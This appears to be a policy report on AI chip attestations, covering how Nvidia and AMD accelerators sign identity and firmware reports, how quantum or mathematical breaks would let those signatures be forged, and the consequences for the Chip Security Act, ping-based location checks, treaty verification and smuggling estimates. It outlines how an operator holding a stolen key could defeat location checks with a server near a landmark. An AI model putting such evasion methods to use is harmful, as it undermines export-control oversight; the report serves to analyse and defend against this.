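# Governance Options for AI Chips Whose Attestations Can Be Forged

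## How a chip vouches for itself, and how that can fail

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Most accelerators in data centres are graphics processing units (GPUs), and Nvidia and AMD are two of the main designers. Recent accelerators can produce an attestation, a statement signed by the chip about its identity and the software it runs, which a remote party can check. Manufacturers introduced the feature for cloud customers, who want evidence that a rented chip is genuine and correctly configured before they put confidential data on it. Under proposals for export controls and AI treaties, a regulator or treaty partner would request attestations to learn which chips exist, where they are and what they run.

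An attestation is only as trustworthy as the signature on it. The published designs use elliptic-curve or RSA signatures, which a large enough quantum computer would break and new mathematics might. Someone without the chip could then forge its attestations, and manufacturers may have no safe way to put new keys into many of the chips already in use. A regime that relied on attestations would need another way to deal with those chips. It could disregard their attestations from a set date or as soon as someone finds a break, count the chips under rules that assume the worst, send inspectors to examine and seal them, or monitor whole data centres from outside. The choice depends on how many old chips are still running and on exactly what a forger can do.

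### One attestation, step by step

A signer produces a digital signature with a private key, which it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. In an accelerator, the private key that matters most is the device key, which the manufacturer fixes in one chip only. Someone who receives a public key also needs to know whose it is, so the manufacturer issues a certificate, a short file that identifies the chip, states its public key and carries the manufacturer's signature. There are usually several certificates in a certificate chain, each signed with the key described in the next one up. The key at the top, the root, has nothing above it, so the verifier must already have a trustworthy copy.

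Nvidia's H100 was the first commercial GPU with a confidential-computing mode, in which the hardware shields a customer's data and code from the machine's operator. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), written for Nvidia, describes the attestation procedure. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) adds details from patents, driver code and experiments.

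The exchange starts with the verifier, a program acting for whoever wants the evidence. It generates a nonce, a fresh random number of at least 128 bits, and sends it to the chip. The chip puts the nonce and its measurements into a report. Each measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. In practice, any change to the firmware gives a different fingerprint. An H100 report holds 64 measurement records. The chip signs the report and returns it.

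The verifier then checks the certificates. Gu and colleagues count five for an H100, from lowest to highest: the certificates for the key that signed the report, the chip's identity, the provisioning authority, the GPU model and Nvidia's root. The chip supplies the lower two and the driver on the host machine supplies the rest. A dishonest host could therefore substitute its own root certificate, so the verifier discards the one it receives and uses its own copy of Nvidia's. It checks every signature in the chain and queries an Nvidia server to see whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates. If they all pass, it uses the public key in the lowest certificate to check the signature on the report.

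The last step is to check whether the reported firmware is acceptable. Nvidia publishes reference values for each driver and firmware version in signed files, and the verifier compares them with the measurements one by one. Any mismatch means that the GPU is not in an expected state, although Nertney allows for a policy of tolerating differences the verifier's owner already knows about. Customers can run the whole verification themselves or leave it to Nvidia's remote attestation service. Intel's attestation service checks the central processor's evidence itself but forwards the GPU's to Nvidia.

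The nonce prevents anyone from reusing an old reply. The certificate chain excludes chips whose keys the manufacturer never certified, and the reference values detect altered firmware on a genuine chip. None of these checks stops someone who has a genuine chip's private key. That person can sign the new nonce, attach the chip's real certificates, which are not secret, and report whatever measurements the verifier expects.

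### What the factory fixes for good

According to Nertney, each H100 has a unique device key, a 384-bit elliptic-curve key. Nvidia burns the private half into fuses, tiny circuit elements that the factory sets once. It destroys every other copy during manufacture and keeps the public half on record. As Gu and colleagues read Nvidia's patents, only one security processor on the chip can access the key. The boot ROM, which holds the first code to run after a reset, is also permanent. Most other firmware can be changed, and the chip accepts an update if it carries Nvidia's signature.

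At each full reset, the chip derives a separate attestation key to sign its reports, and the device key signs a certificate for it. A reset does not make a compromised chip trustworthy again, because the derivation is deterministic and the same device key certifies every attestation key for the life of the chip.

Other Nvidia equipment works in a similar way. For the switch units of its GB200 racks, Nvidia lists ECDSA, the standard elliptic-curve signature algorithm, on the 384-bit curve P-384, and Nvidia (2025) gives the same curve for its networking devices. The feature is also available on chips other than the H100. Nvidia's release notes on the firmware needed for confidential computing cover the H200 and two chips made for the Chinese market, the H20 and H800, and list the mode as generally available on the newer B200. Nvidia also advertises hardware-level attestation for its Vera Rubin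 racks.

AMD has been less specific about its accelerators. It lists secure boot and an attested device identity among the features of its Instinct MI350 GPUs. For the later MI455X, it describes a silicon root of trust, the fixed circuitry where the chain of checks begins. Neither description names a signature scheme or key size. AMD does give these details for its EPYC server processors, which are not AI accelerators. Its *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) puts two 4,096-bit RSA keys, a root and an intermediate, at the top of the certificate chain, generally with a separate pair for each product. Below them, each chip has an ECDSA key on P-384 that changes with the firmware version. The root and intermediate certificates are valid for 25 years from issue. The Instinct GPUs may or may not follow the same arrangement.

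A post-quantum signature, one designed to resist attack by quantum computers, needs a new key, and an old chip may have no good place to put it. Bin Junaid (2026), in *Zirah*, had this problem with a small home-built signing device. Its secure element, a chip that holds an elliptic-curve key and never releases it, could not store the 4,032-byte private key of ML-DSA-65, a version of the main post-quantum signature standard, or do the arithmetic. Bin Junaid put the key in a microcontroller's ordinary memory instead. On an earlier board, before read protection was switched on, a debugger could copy the key out, and the copy then produced a valid signature with no device present. A data-centre GPU's processors could probably do the arithmetic. Storage is harder, because an update can deliver a new key but cannot add fuses to hold it. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Design of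 a Post-Quantum Cryptographic Accelerator*, add that hardware roots of trust stay in use for a decade or more and cannot be patched remotely.

Some chips may have post-quantum keys before anyone breaks RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography. Manufacturers may find a safe way to add the keys, or newer designs may include them from the start. Caliptra 2.0 (CHIPS Alliance, 2025), an open root-of-trust design with post-quantum support, would allow the latter. The governance options for forgeable attestations concern the other chips, legacy accelerators whose attestations still depend on RSA or elliptic-curve keys.

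### From the public key to the private key

The two keys of a pair belong together mathematically. Whoever picks the private key can compute the public key from it in a fraction of a second, and security depends on the reverse computation being hopelessly slow. The public key is in plain view in the certificate, so the private key is the one thing a forger lacks. To break one of these schemes is, for practical purposes, to find a feasible way of computing it. (In principle someone might discover how to forge signatures without ever learning the key, which would leave the verifier no better off.)

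A small RSA example shows how this works. The public key contains the product of two primes, here 3 × 11 = 33, and an exponent, say 3. The private exponent is 7, because 3 × 7 = 21 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. To sign the message 2, the holder computes 2⁷ = 128 and divides by 33, and the remainder, 29, is the signature. Anyone can check it by raising 29 to the public exponent, which gives 24,389, and dividing by 33, which leaves the original message, 2. To work out the private exponent, an outsider needs the 20, and finding that requires factoring 33. Factoring 33 is easy, but a 4,096-bit RSA number has more than 1,200 digits, and no known method on ordinary computers can factor it in any useful time.

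In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a method by which a quantum computer could. It exploits a repeating pattern. Take the successive powers of 5 and keep only their remainders after division by 33:

5, 25, 26, 31, 23, 16, 14, 4, 20, 1, and then 5 again.

The pattern has length ten, and its fifth entry, halfway through, is 23. The numbers on either side of 23 each share a factor with 33: 22 shares 11, and 24 shares 3. This works because 23² leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 33, so 23² − 1 = 22 × 24 is a multiple of 33 and must contain both of its factors. Not every starting number gives a result, but a few tries are enough.

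For a 1,200-digit number, the pattern is too long for an ordinary computer to find its length. A quantum computer can do the calculation on a superposition of a vast number of exponents. An operation called the quantum Fourier transform then cancels most of the possible outcomes, and those left reveal the pattern's length. The remaining steps require only school arithmetic.

Elliptic-curve keys fall to the same idea. The curve supplies a set of points, a rule for adding two points to get a third, and an agreed starting point G. The private key is a number d, and the public key is the point Q = dG, that is, G added to itself d times. On P-384 the best general attack known for ordinary computers takes roughly 2¹⁹² steps to get from Q back to d. Shor's algorithm evaluates the function

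f(x, y) = xG + yQ = (x + dy)G,

whose value stays the same when x goes up by d and y goes down by 1. This is again a repeating pattern, and the private key is written into its spacing.

The work in Shor's algorithm grows only moderately with key length, so longer keys add little protection against it. Bin Junaid reports that NIST, the US standards agency, is retiring ECDSA at every key strength for this reason. P-384 is harder than 4,096-bit RSA for an ordinary computer to break, but easier for a quantum computer because its numbers are much shorter. A purely mathematical discovery could take any form, and might break only one of the two families.

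Once a forger has the private key, the verifier cannot tell a good forgery from a genuine reply by checking the signature. The check uses only a public key, a report and a signature, so a signature computed on a laptop passes just as one computed inside the chip does. The verifier has to rely on other clues, such as one chip appearing to answer from two data centres in the same minute, or a register listing the chip as scrapped.

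### One certifying key, or many device keys

The damage a break does to the regime depends on which key in the chain is broken. The manufacturer signs chip certificates with certifying keys, which are its root key and the intermediate keys below it. Someone who computes one of these keys can generate a new key pair, issue a certificate for it and present an accelerator that no factory ever made. They can do the same for a hundred thousand more invented chips without repeating the computation. They can also issue a second certificate in the name of a real chip, so that after the chip is smuggled out of a data centre, it can still appear to be answering from there.

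If only device keys are open to attack, a forger has to choose a real chip, get its certificate and run the whole computation for that chip's key. The result can impersonate only that chip. A hypothetical quantum computer that needed one day per key would take about 274 years to break the keys of 100,000 chips, so its owner would presumably reserve it for the few that mattered most. This protection depends on how much computation each key takes. If new mathematics cut the work to a minute on an ordinary server, the same 100,000 keys would take about 70 days, and a second server would halve that.

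An attacker who could choose which key to break would target the certifying key. If the manufacturer uses the same curve at every level, that key is no harder to break than a single device key. The damage is therefore limited to one chip at a time only if something protects the upper part of the chain, and a different cryptographic scheme can do this. AMD's server processors use RSA in the upper part of the chain and elliptic curves below it. Breaking only elliptic curves would expose these chips one at a time, while breaking only RSA would expose a whole product at once.

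The manufacturer can also repair the upper part of the chain afterwards. Because certificates are files rather than circuits, Nvidia can issue new ones, with post-quantum signatures, for the public keys that its chips already have. If Nvidia still follows the practice Nertney described, it has those public keys on record and would not need to collect them from the chips. The issuer could also be someone other than the manufacturer. A device identity specification from the Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware, allows other owners of a root key to certify devices under it, and a regulator could take that role. Reissuing certificates takes much less work than anything that involves visiting the chips, but it does not strengthen the device keys. It also depends on complete records that nobody has tampered with, on verifiers that stop accepting the old certificates,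 and, for a design like AMD's, on a separate entry for each firmware version.

Device keys can also leak without any progress in mathematics. Gu and colleagues describe a threat model in which a dishonest cloud operator may reflash the GPU's firmware or tap its connection to the processor, but they exclude advanced physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package, as impractical. That is reasonable for a bank renting GPUs by the hour, but a regulator has to consider an owner who may have the chip for years, along with a laboratory and a motive. Physical extraction would still go chip by chip and would probably ruin some of them, so it resembles an expensive attack on single device keys, whereas an attacker who broke the signature scheme would not need the chip at all.

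New certificates would also not protect the signature checks that the chip itself performs. An H100 verifies Nvidia's signature before it runs new firmware. If someone could forge that signature, the owner of a genuine chip might be able to load firmware that reports false measurements, without needing a forged identity. How well this would work depends on which measurements the permanent boot code takes itself. Some proposed controls would extend the problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026) describes a design in which thousands of small circuits on a chip use ECDSA to check a usage licence against public keys in mask ROM, a memory permanently set at the factory. Anyone who computed the private key for one of these public keys could write licences for every chip that contains that public key, and no update could replace it.

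## What export rules and proposed treaties would ask chips to prove

An export regulator would use attestations to check whether a chip sold to a buyer in one country has ended up in another. A treaty partner would also want to know what the chip computes, since an AI treaty would mostly restrict which models companies and governments may train and deploy. Export rules that require attestations are closer to becoming law than a treaty is. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have repeatedly got around the restrictions. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 450,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. The true figure is very uncertain because researchers have to extrapolate from detected schemes.

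### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, before Congress since May 2025, would have the US Commerce Department require some means of checking that exported AI chips have not gone to a forbidden destination. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version in March 2026, by 42 votes to 0 according to The Lobby News' running bill tracker, *Chip Security Act* (2025). Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026) reports a move in July to add three export-control measures to the annual defence authorisation bill. The House passed its version of that bill the same month, according to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026).

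On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. Scott was the last lawmaker who had to approve the plan, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). As of 4 December, negotiators had not released the final text. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act will probably become law.

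The most detailed recent wording comes from an amendment to the House defence bill dated 28 June. In it, Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed four kinds of "chip security mechanism" that Commerce could accept:

- periodic on-site audits or inventories;
- periodic statements that no chip is missing, from a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another body that Commerce considers reliable, on condition that the US company or its subsidiaries keep secure control of the chips through to repair and disposal;
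- ping-based location verification, which times a chip's reply to a trusted server;
- any other method that Commerce finds can show with significant confidence that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern.

The amendment's "attestations" are statements made by people at companies, not signed by chips. Of the three named methods, only ping-based verification normally needs the chip's own key. If someone broke the signature scheme, Commerce could therefore turn to audits without a new law. The published text of the original Senate bill allowed for a "physical security mechanism" but gave no examples, so it was unclear whether an audit would count.

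Audits under the Act might be easy to evade, though. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" does not mean random or at short notice, and that an operator who knows the date can move chips in or out beforehand. Rehman is a blogger with no legal training, but this objection doesn't depend on legal expertise. Commerce could fix the problem by requiring surprise visits in its rules.

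The amendment covers chips and computers under export classification numbers 3A090, 4A090 and 5A002.z, along with related entries and functionally equivalent products. It applies only to data-centre products and excludes central processors, network switches and anything inside the United States. The main duty applies when someone exports, re-exports or transfers a product within a foreign country, so chips already sold raise a separate legal question. The amendment would allow but not require Commerce to keep a register of each covered product's location and current user.

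If the president signs the bill in December 2026, Commerce will have until about July 2027 (210 days) to report on suitable mechanisms and until September (270 days) to propose rules. The final rule and the requirement are due within a year. An assessment of possible improvements is due after two years, and Commerce then has up to two more years to require them, possibly until December 2030. Rehman notes that the May 2025 version allowed only 180 days for the first requirement.

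Other parts of the bill also became weaker. The March text that Rehman quotes required the final rule to include a duty to tell Commerce when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, or when there are signs of tampering or spoofing. In Huizenga's version, the rule "may" include that duty. Commerce could also waive any requirement it found to be an undue burden on US competitiveness, if several other conditions held and it gave Congress 30 days' notice.

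The amendment does not direct Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware, so chips would most likely sign their replies with the keys they already have. The reporting duty, if it survives, would not catch a good forgery, because the check would pass and there would be nothing to report. Nothing explicitly requires an estimate of what it would cost to defeat the mechanisms at scale until the two-year assessment.

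### Locating a chip by timing its reply

Ping-based location verification limits how far away a chip can be by timing its signed reply to a server at a known place, called a landmark. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. Signals in ordinary optical fibre cover about 200 km. The measured delay includes the journey out, the chip's processing and the journey back, so:

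maximum distance = signal speed × (measured delay − shortest possible processing time) ÷ 2

Suppose a landmark in Singapore gets a reply after 6 milliseconds, and the chip needs at least 1 millisecond to sign. That leaves at most 5 milliseconds of travel, or 2.5 each way, which puts the chip within 500 km if the signal went through fibre. A cautious regulator would assume nothing about the cable and use the speed of light, which gives 750 km. Whatever sent this reply is not in China, because the southern tip of Hainan island is roughly 2,000 km from Singapore and the round trip would take more than 13 milliseconds even at the speed of light.

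A congested network or a roundabout route can only make a chip seem further away than it is. An operator therefore gains nothing by adding delay, and a slow reply proves little about where the chip is. Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, put the method's accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A signal in fibre travels that distance and back in about a third of a millisecond. That accuracy is enough to tell most countries apart but not two data centres in the same city.

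The landmark sends a nonce, times the chip's signed reply and checks the signature. The calculation limits how far away the replying device can be, but only the signature connects that device to a particular chip. Without it, any computer in Singapore could answer for any chip. An operator who had moved the chip to China could forward the nonce there and send back the genuine signature, but the extra distance would lengthen the delay. If the operator has the private key, however, they can put it in a cheap computer near the landmark, which will sign every nonce on time, and the 750 km limit will correctly describe the location of that computer instead of the chip's.

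CSET researchers compared five groups of methods for locating chips: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation, which includes ping-based verification. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, told Tavenner that a good method must be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and that only physical inspections and ping-based verification currently qualify. In the comparison, ping-based verification was also the more cost-effective of the two. If attestations could be forged, ping-based verification would no longer be secure, and physical inspection would be the only method CSET examined that still qualified.

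### The industry's objection and Nvidia's own tool

Chip companies have objected that Congress would be mandating tracking methods that nobody has properly tested. Some of the amendment's wording fits that concern, since Commerce must study costs first and may require only techniques that are feasible when the law takes effect. But Nvidia seems to have been less doubtful in private. According to a summary by Newsroom America, *MIT Technology Review* reported in November 2026 that the company had told Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's backers, that the bill's tracking requirements were technically doable.

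Nvidia's actions since then support Foster. On 30 November the company announced that it would require cloud providers outside the United States that rent out its GPUs to use Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service it introduced in 2025. The service covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, and its identity and location records feed into Commerce Department audits, as Stanciuc reported in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (2026). It estimates location from server telemetry and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia has not given a start date for the requirement.

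A tool that works for 100,000 GPUs is good evidence that tracking is feasible, but weaker evidence that it works against smugglers, since the early users had no obvious reason to cheat. The service also depends on signatures only for some chips. NVIDIA describes daily integrity checks in which a small program on the host machine collects signed measurements from each GPU and sends them to NVIDIA's attestation service. These checks are supported on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Older Hopper chips, including the H100, can use the monitoring service but not its attestation feature, even though the H100 can produce attestations. For Hopper chips, a regulator would already depend on reports from software on a machine the operator controls, so a broken signature scheme would make little difference to this tool.

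### Six layers for checking a treaty

Treaty verification is less advanced, and its requirements are broader. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could check rules on work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. States would have to confirm that each declared use was described truthfully and complied with the rules, and that nobody was using chips for undeclared work in known or hidden data centres. Drawing on 18 expert interviews, the paper proposes six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could in principle be sufficient on its own if fully built.

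The first layer uses security features inside the chips, such as confidential computing and secure boot, which lets only approved firmware start. The chips could keep logs of their activity for confidential analysis, and the other side would rely on attestations that the logs were genuine. This is the only layer that depends on chip keys. It could give the most detailed view of what the chips did, with the smallest margin of error. Baker and colleagues warn that chips with insecure features might need replacing.

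The second and third layers use equipment outside the chips. Network taps would copy the data passing between chips so that analysts could compare it with the declared work. Analog sensors would measure physical quantities such as power use. A separate trusted cluster would re-run parts of the declared computation to check that the results match. The remaining three layers depend on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence.

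Five of the six layers would therefore still work if someone broke the chips' signature scheme. Taps and sensors would presumably sign their records too, but states have not installed them yet and could require post-quantum signatures from the start. Some of these devices could be added to existing chips, so owners would not have to replace their older accelerators.

The surviving layers are not ready, however. Baker and colleagues expect that inspected states could get around both the on-chip and off-chip layers until researchers make substantial progress. The three human layers could start sooner, but their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how well they keep quiet. The on-chip layer has unsolved problems even when its signatures are sound. If those signatures became forgeable in the next few years, export regulators would lose a tool they had just started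 using, whereas treaty negotiators would mostly lose one they had only planned to use.

### What 10,000 valid replies would no longer prove

Suppose a cloud company has an export licence for 10,000 accelerators in a single building. Every day a nearby landmark sends each chip a nonce. All 10,000 replies have valid signatures, report approved firmware and arrive quickly enough to put the sender within 100 km of the landmark. If the signatures are sound, the regulator can conclude that 10,000 different genuine chips are in that area and running approved firmware.

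Then a research group publishes a fast way to compute elliptic-curve private keys. The next day's replies look the same. All 10,000 chips may still be in the building, or 4,000 may be abroad with a single server signing for them, or the building may be empty. The regulator has no evidence that any chip has left, but it can no longer use the replies to rule that out.

| Claim | What the regulator can no longer conclude | Evidence that does not need chip keys |
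|---|---|---|
| Identity | That a reply comes from the chip named in the certificate | Serial numbers and physical features that an inspector examines |
| Location | That the chip is within 100 km | An inspector's sight of the chip; timing still limits the distance to whatever replied |
| Firmware state | That the chip runs approved firmware | Very little, except perhaps a direct reading of stored firmware |
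| Workload | That signed logs describe what the chips computed | Network taps, power measurements and re-running part of the declared work |
| Number of chips | That 10,000 valid replies mean 10,000 chips | A count on site; factory and shipping records of how many chips the company received |

How quickly identity claims become unreliable depends on which key the operator can compute. If the operator can compute one device key a day, it would need about eleven years to impersonate all 4,000 missing chips, and the regulator would still have good reason to believe most of the replies for some time. With the manufacturer's certifying key, the operator could impersonate all 4,000 at once. In either case, a regulator that sent its own nonces and kept its own log still has evidence of where the chips were before the break, unless someone had found the method earlier and kept it secret.

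Proving a chip's location depends on proving its identity. When attestations can be forged, the timing still shows that something within 100 km has the right keys, but in the example that might be one small server. An inspector who finds a chip in the building has evidence that no one can forge remotely, although it covers only the time of the visit.

Firmware claims are the hardest to verify without attestation. Even an inspector who has the real chip cannot rely on the firmware version it reports, since the owner may have used a forged firmware signature to load code that reports a false version. Reading the stored firmware with separate equipment might help, but it would be slow with 10,000 chips and would show only what was stored at that moment.

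The Chip Security Act does not require information about workloads, so forgeable workload logs would mainly be a problem for a treaty. The chips in the example might have signed logs recording that they trained one declared model. If those logs could be forged, another party could still re-run samples of the training and compare the results. A match would support the claim that the declared training took place, but would not show that the chips did nothing else. To check that, inspectors would need to know how much computing the whole site had done, which sensors outside the chips could help measure.

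Export regulators want to confirm a minimum number of chips, to check that all 10,000 licensed chips are still at the site. Valid replies could show this before attestations could be forged, but cannot afterwards. A treaty that capped the site at 10,000 chips would need to confirm a maximum. Attestations alone could never do this, because an undeclared chip that stays off the network sends no reply. Negotiators could compare the replies with complete factory records to find out which chips were unaccounted for. Once attestations could be forged, they would still know how many chips the factory had made, but no longer how many were replying.

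Forgeable attestations also weaken the evidence against a company that cheats. Before the break, a valid reply from one of the 10,000 chips to a landmark in Shenzhen would have been strong evidence of smuggling. Afterwards, the company could say that a competitor had forged the reply, and the regulator would have to send someone to the building to check whether the chip was still there.

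## How many old chips will still be running

A regulator can inspect one disputed chip in person, but whether it can inspect every legacy accelerator depends on how many are still in use when someone breaks the signature scheme. No public register lists them, so an estimate has to start from sales and subtract the chips that have failed or that nobody wants to run any more. The subtraction is the harder part because someone else may keep using a chip after its first owner gives it up.

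### What manufacturers have sold

Most public estimates of AI chip numbers come from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Its database, *AI Chip Sales*, draws on company accounts, analysts and press reports. For most of its estimates, the top of the 90% range is about twice the bottom. To add up different kinds of chips, Epoch converts them to H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100. One of Google's TPU v7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100s.

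The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. The table adds up Epoch AI's quarterly estimates for each chip model. Nvidia's figures run from 2022 to late October 2025, and the other companies' figures cover slightly different periods.

| Chips | Units sold (millions) | H100-equivalents (millions) |
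|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100, A800 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Nvidia H100, H200, H800 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Nvidia H20 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Nvidia B200, B300 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| Google TPUs | 5.7 | 3.1 |
| Amazon Trainium, Inferentia | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| AMD Instinct | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Huawei Ascend | 1.3 | 0.7 |

The A100s matter less here because they predate confidential computing and have no comparable attestation to forge. The later Nvidia chips in the table total about 8.5 million units, or 11.1 million H100-equivalents. That is a reasonable minimum for the number of legacy accelerators sold by late 2025. It excludes chips from other designers, whose signature schemes are less well documented.

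The number has grown since. Nvidia sold about a million of these chips in the third quarter of 2025. It has recently begun shipping the next generation, Rubin, but according to Epoch AI it had booked no Rubin sales when its quarter ended in July 2026. Unless Rubin chips come with post-quantum keys, they will be legacy accelerators too.

Total computing power is growing much faster than the number of chips because newer chips are more powerful. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, of which about 16 million were operating, and that the world's stock had tripled in a year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. They also estimate that 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 is in the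 United States and about 10% is in China.

### What smugglers have moved to China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate corresponds to about 466,000 chips, which made up about 3% of the world's computing power at the time and roughly a third of China's.

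Epoch made the estimate in two ways. The first method starts from the roughly 157,000 chips that prosecutors or journalists say left the legal supply chain, and scales that number up to account for undetected cases. The second starts from the number of dealers in China and how many chips each one sells. The methods gave about 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents, respectively. They are not fully independent, because some of the same chips probably appear in both. The first also depends heavily on an assumed detection rate of around 25%, which Epoch chose partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. If investigators catch only one case in ten, the true total is far higher.

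Two alleged schemes account for most of the detected chips. In the first, US prosecutors have accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion, which Epoch estimates contained around 80,000 chips. The second involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. According to press reports that Epoch cites, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The allegations are largely unproven, and the missing chips may not all have reached China. Import records and an equipment catalogue revealed the Megaspeed gap without any use of chip signatures. Forged attestations would be most useful in a case like this, where an operator has to account for 50,000 missing chips.

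China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* describes this gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, examined six months of government records and concluded that its count of diverted chips was almost certainly too low.

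### Failure, depreciation and obsolescence

A chip can stop working, lose its value in a company's accounts, or cost more to run than it earns. People often call any of these the end of the chip's lifespan, but only permanent failure is certain to remove the chip from a regulator's count.

The best-known failure figures come from Meta, which trained its Llama 3 language model on 16,384 H100s. Over 54 days in 2024 it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions and attributed 148 to faulty GPUs and another 72 to the GPUs' memory. Together those 220 faults amount to 1.3% of the chips in 54 days, or about 9% a year:

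220 ÷ 16,384 × (365 ÷ 54) ≈ 0.09.

This is evidently the 9% annual failure rate that SHINE's *AI's US$400b problem* attributes to a Meta study. But Meta counted interruptions to a training run, not discarded chips. Technicians can fix some faults with a reset and others by replacing a part, so the rate of permanent loss must have been lower.

Meta later published figures for two research clusters that used the older A100. One had about 6.5 failures per thousand server-days and the other about 2.3. At the higher rate, a server with eight chips would fail more than twice a year. If each failure destroyed a chip, the cluster would soon have none left. Neither set of figures shows how many chips the owner eventually scrapped, which is the number a regulator needs.

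Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors in late 2025 that GPUs shipped six years earlier were still running, according to *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025). Nvidia benefits if customers believe this, and the claim would be true even if only a few of those GPUs still worked. One expert in the same article, DeStefano, thought AI chips would probably break down after five to ten years of use.

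Depreciation is an accounting estimate. A company that pays $25,000 for an H100 and expects to use it for six years charges about $4,200 a year against its profits. With a three-year life the charge doubles. In 2025 Alphabet and Microsoft assumed server lives of up to six years and Meta assumed five and a half, while Amazon had just cut its estimate for some servers from six years to five. The investor Michael Burry thinks two or three years is realistic, which would mean the companies have been overstating their profits. Nvidia replied in November 2025 with an unusual public defence of the longer schedules.

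The dispute matters more to shareholders than to regulators, because a chip's book value doesn't affect how well it computes. It could still affect when a chip changes hands. An owner who sells a chip for less than its book value has to report a loss, and may prefer to keep it. That reason for keeping the chip disappears once its book value reaches zero, because any sale is then a gain.

By some accounts, market prices have fallen faster than the schedules imply. The financial analyst Gil Luria told SHINE that chips lose 85% to 90% of their value within three to four years, which would leave a $25,000 H100 worth $2,500 to $3,750. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in March 2025 that the Hopper generation was still fine in only a few circumstances, though he was promoting its successor at the time. Ma (2025) reports an analyst's opposing view that older chips have good uses and do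 not lose value that quickly.

A chip's earnings also depend on the work it does. Older chips are moved off the most demanding jobs first. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it. Bader, another expert quoted in *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout*, estimates that a chip can be used for training for 18 to 24 months and then for inference, the work of answering users' requests, for about five more years.

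An owner with spare electricity and space should switch a chip off only when its work no longer covers the cost of running it. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and Epoch reckons that a data centre uses roughly twice as much power as its chips are rated for. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour:

1.4 kW × $0.08 ≈ $0.11 an hour.

Around the end of 2025, an H100 rented for roughly $2 an hour, about 18 times the cost of its electricity. Computation per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years. If rents halved at the same pace, they would fall to the cost of electricity in a little over ten years, so an H100 might be worth running until about 2036. If rents halved every year instead, they would fall to that level in early 2030.

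The faster decline is plausible. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. New chips therefore have a bigger advantage in this work than a comparison in H100-equivalents would show. Staff, buildings and repairs also cost money, which shortens the time that old chips are worth running.

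Many data centres have no spare electricity, which gives their owners a reason to remove old chips early. A B200 does about three times as much computation per watt as an A100, so replacing A100s with B200s gets more work from the same power. The removed A100s may still earn more than their running costs elsewhere.

### Survivors in 2031 and 2035

A simple survival curve turns these lifespans into numbers. Suppose that a fixed fraction of the remaining chips leaves service in each short interval. The fraction still running after t years is then

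S(t) = exp(−λt),

where λ is the annual rate of loss and 1/λ is the average life. A low λ of 0.1 gives an average life of ten years, the top of DeStefano's range for physical breakdown. It is also close to what would happen if every GPU fault in Meta's training run had been permanent. A high λ of 0.3 gives an average of 3.3 years, near the bottom of the three to five years that DeStefano gives for a chip's economic life.

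Start with the 8.5 million Nvidia chips, and assume that all of them were working at the end of 2025. By the end of 2031, six years later, the low rate leaves

8.5 million × exp(−0.1 × 6) = 8.5 million × 0.55 ≈ 4.7 million.

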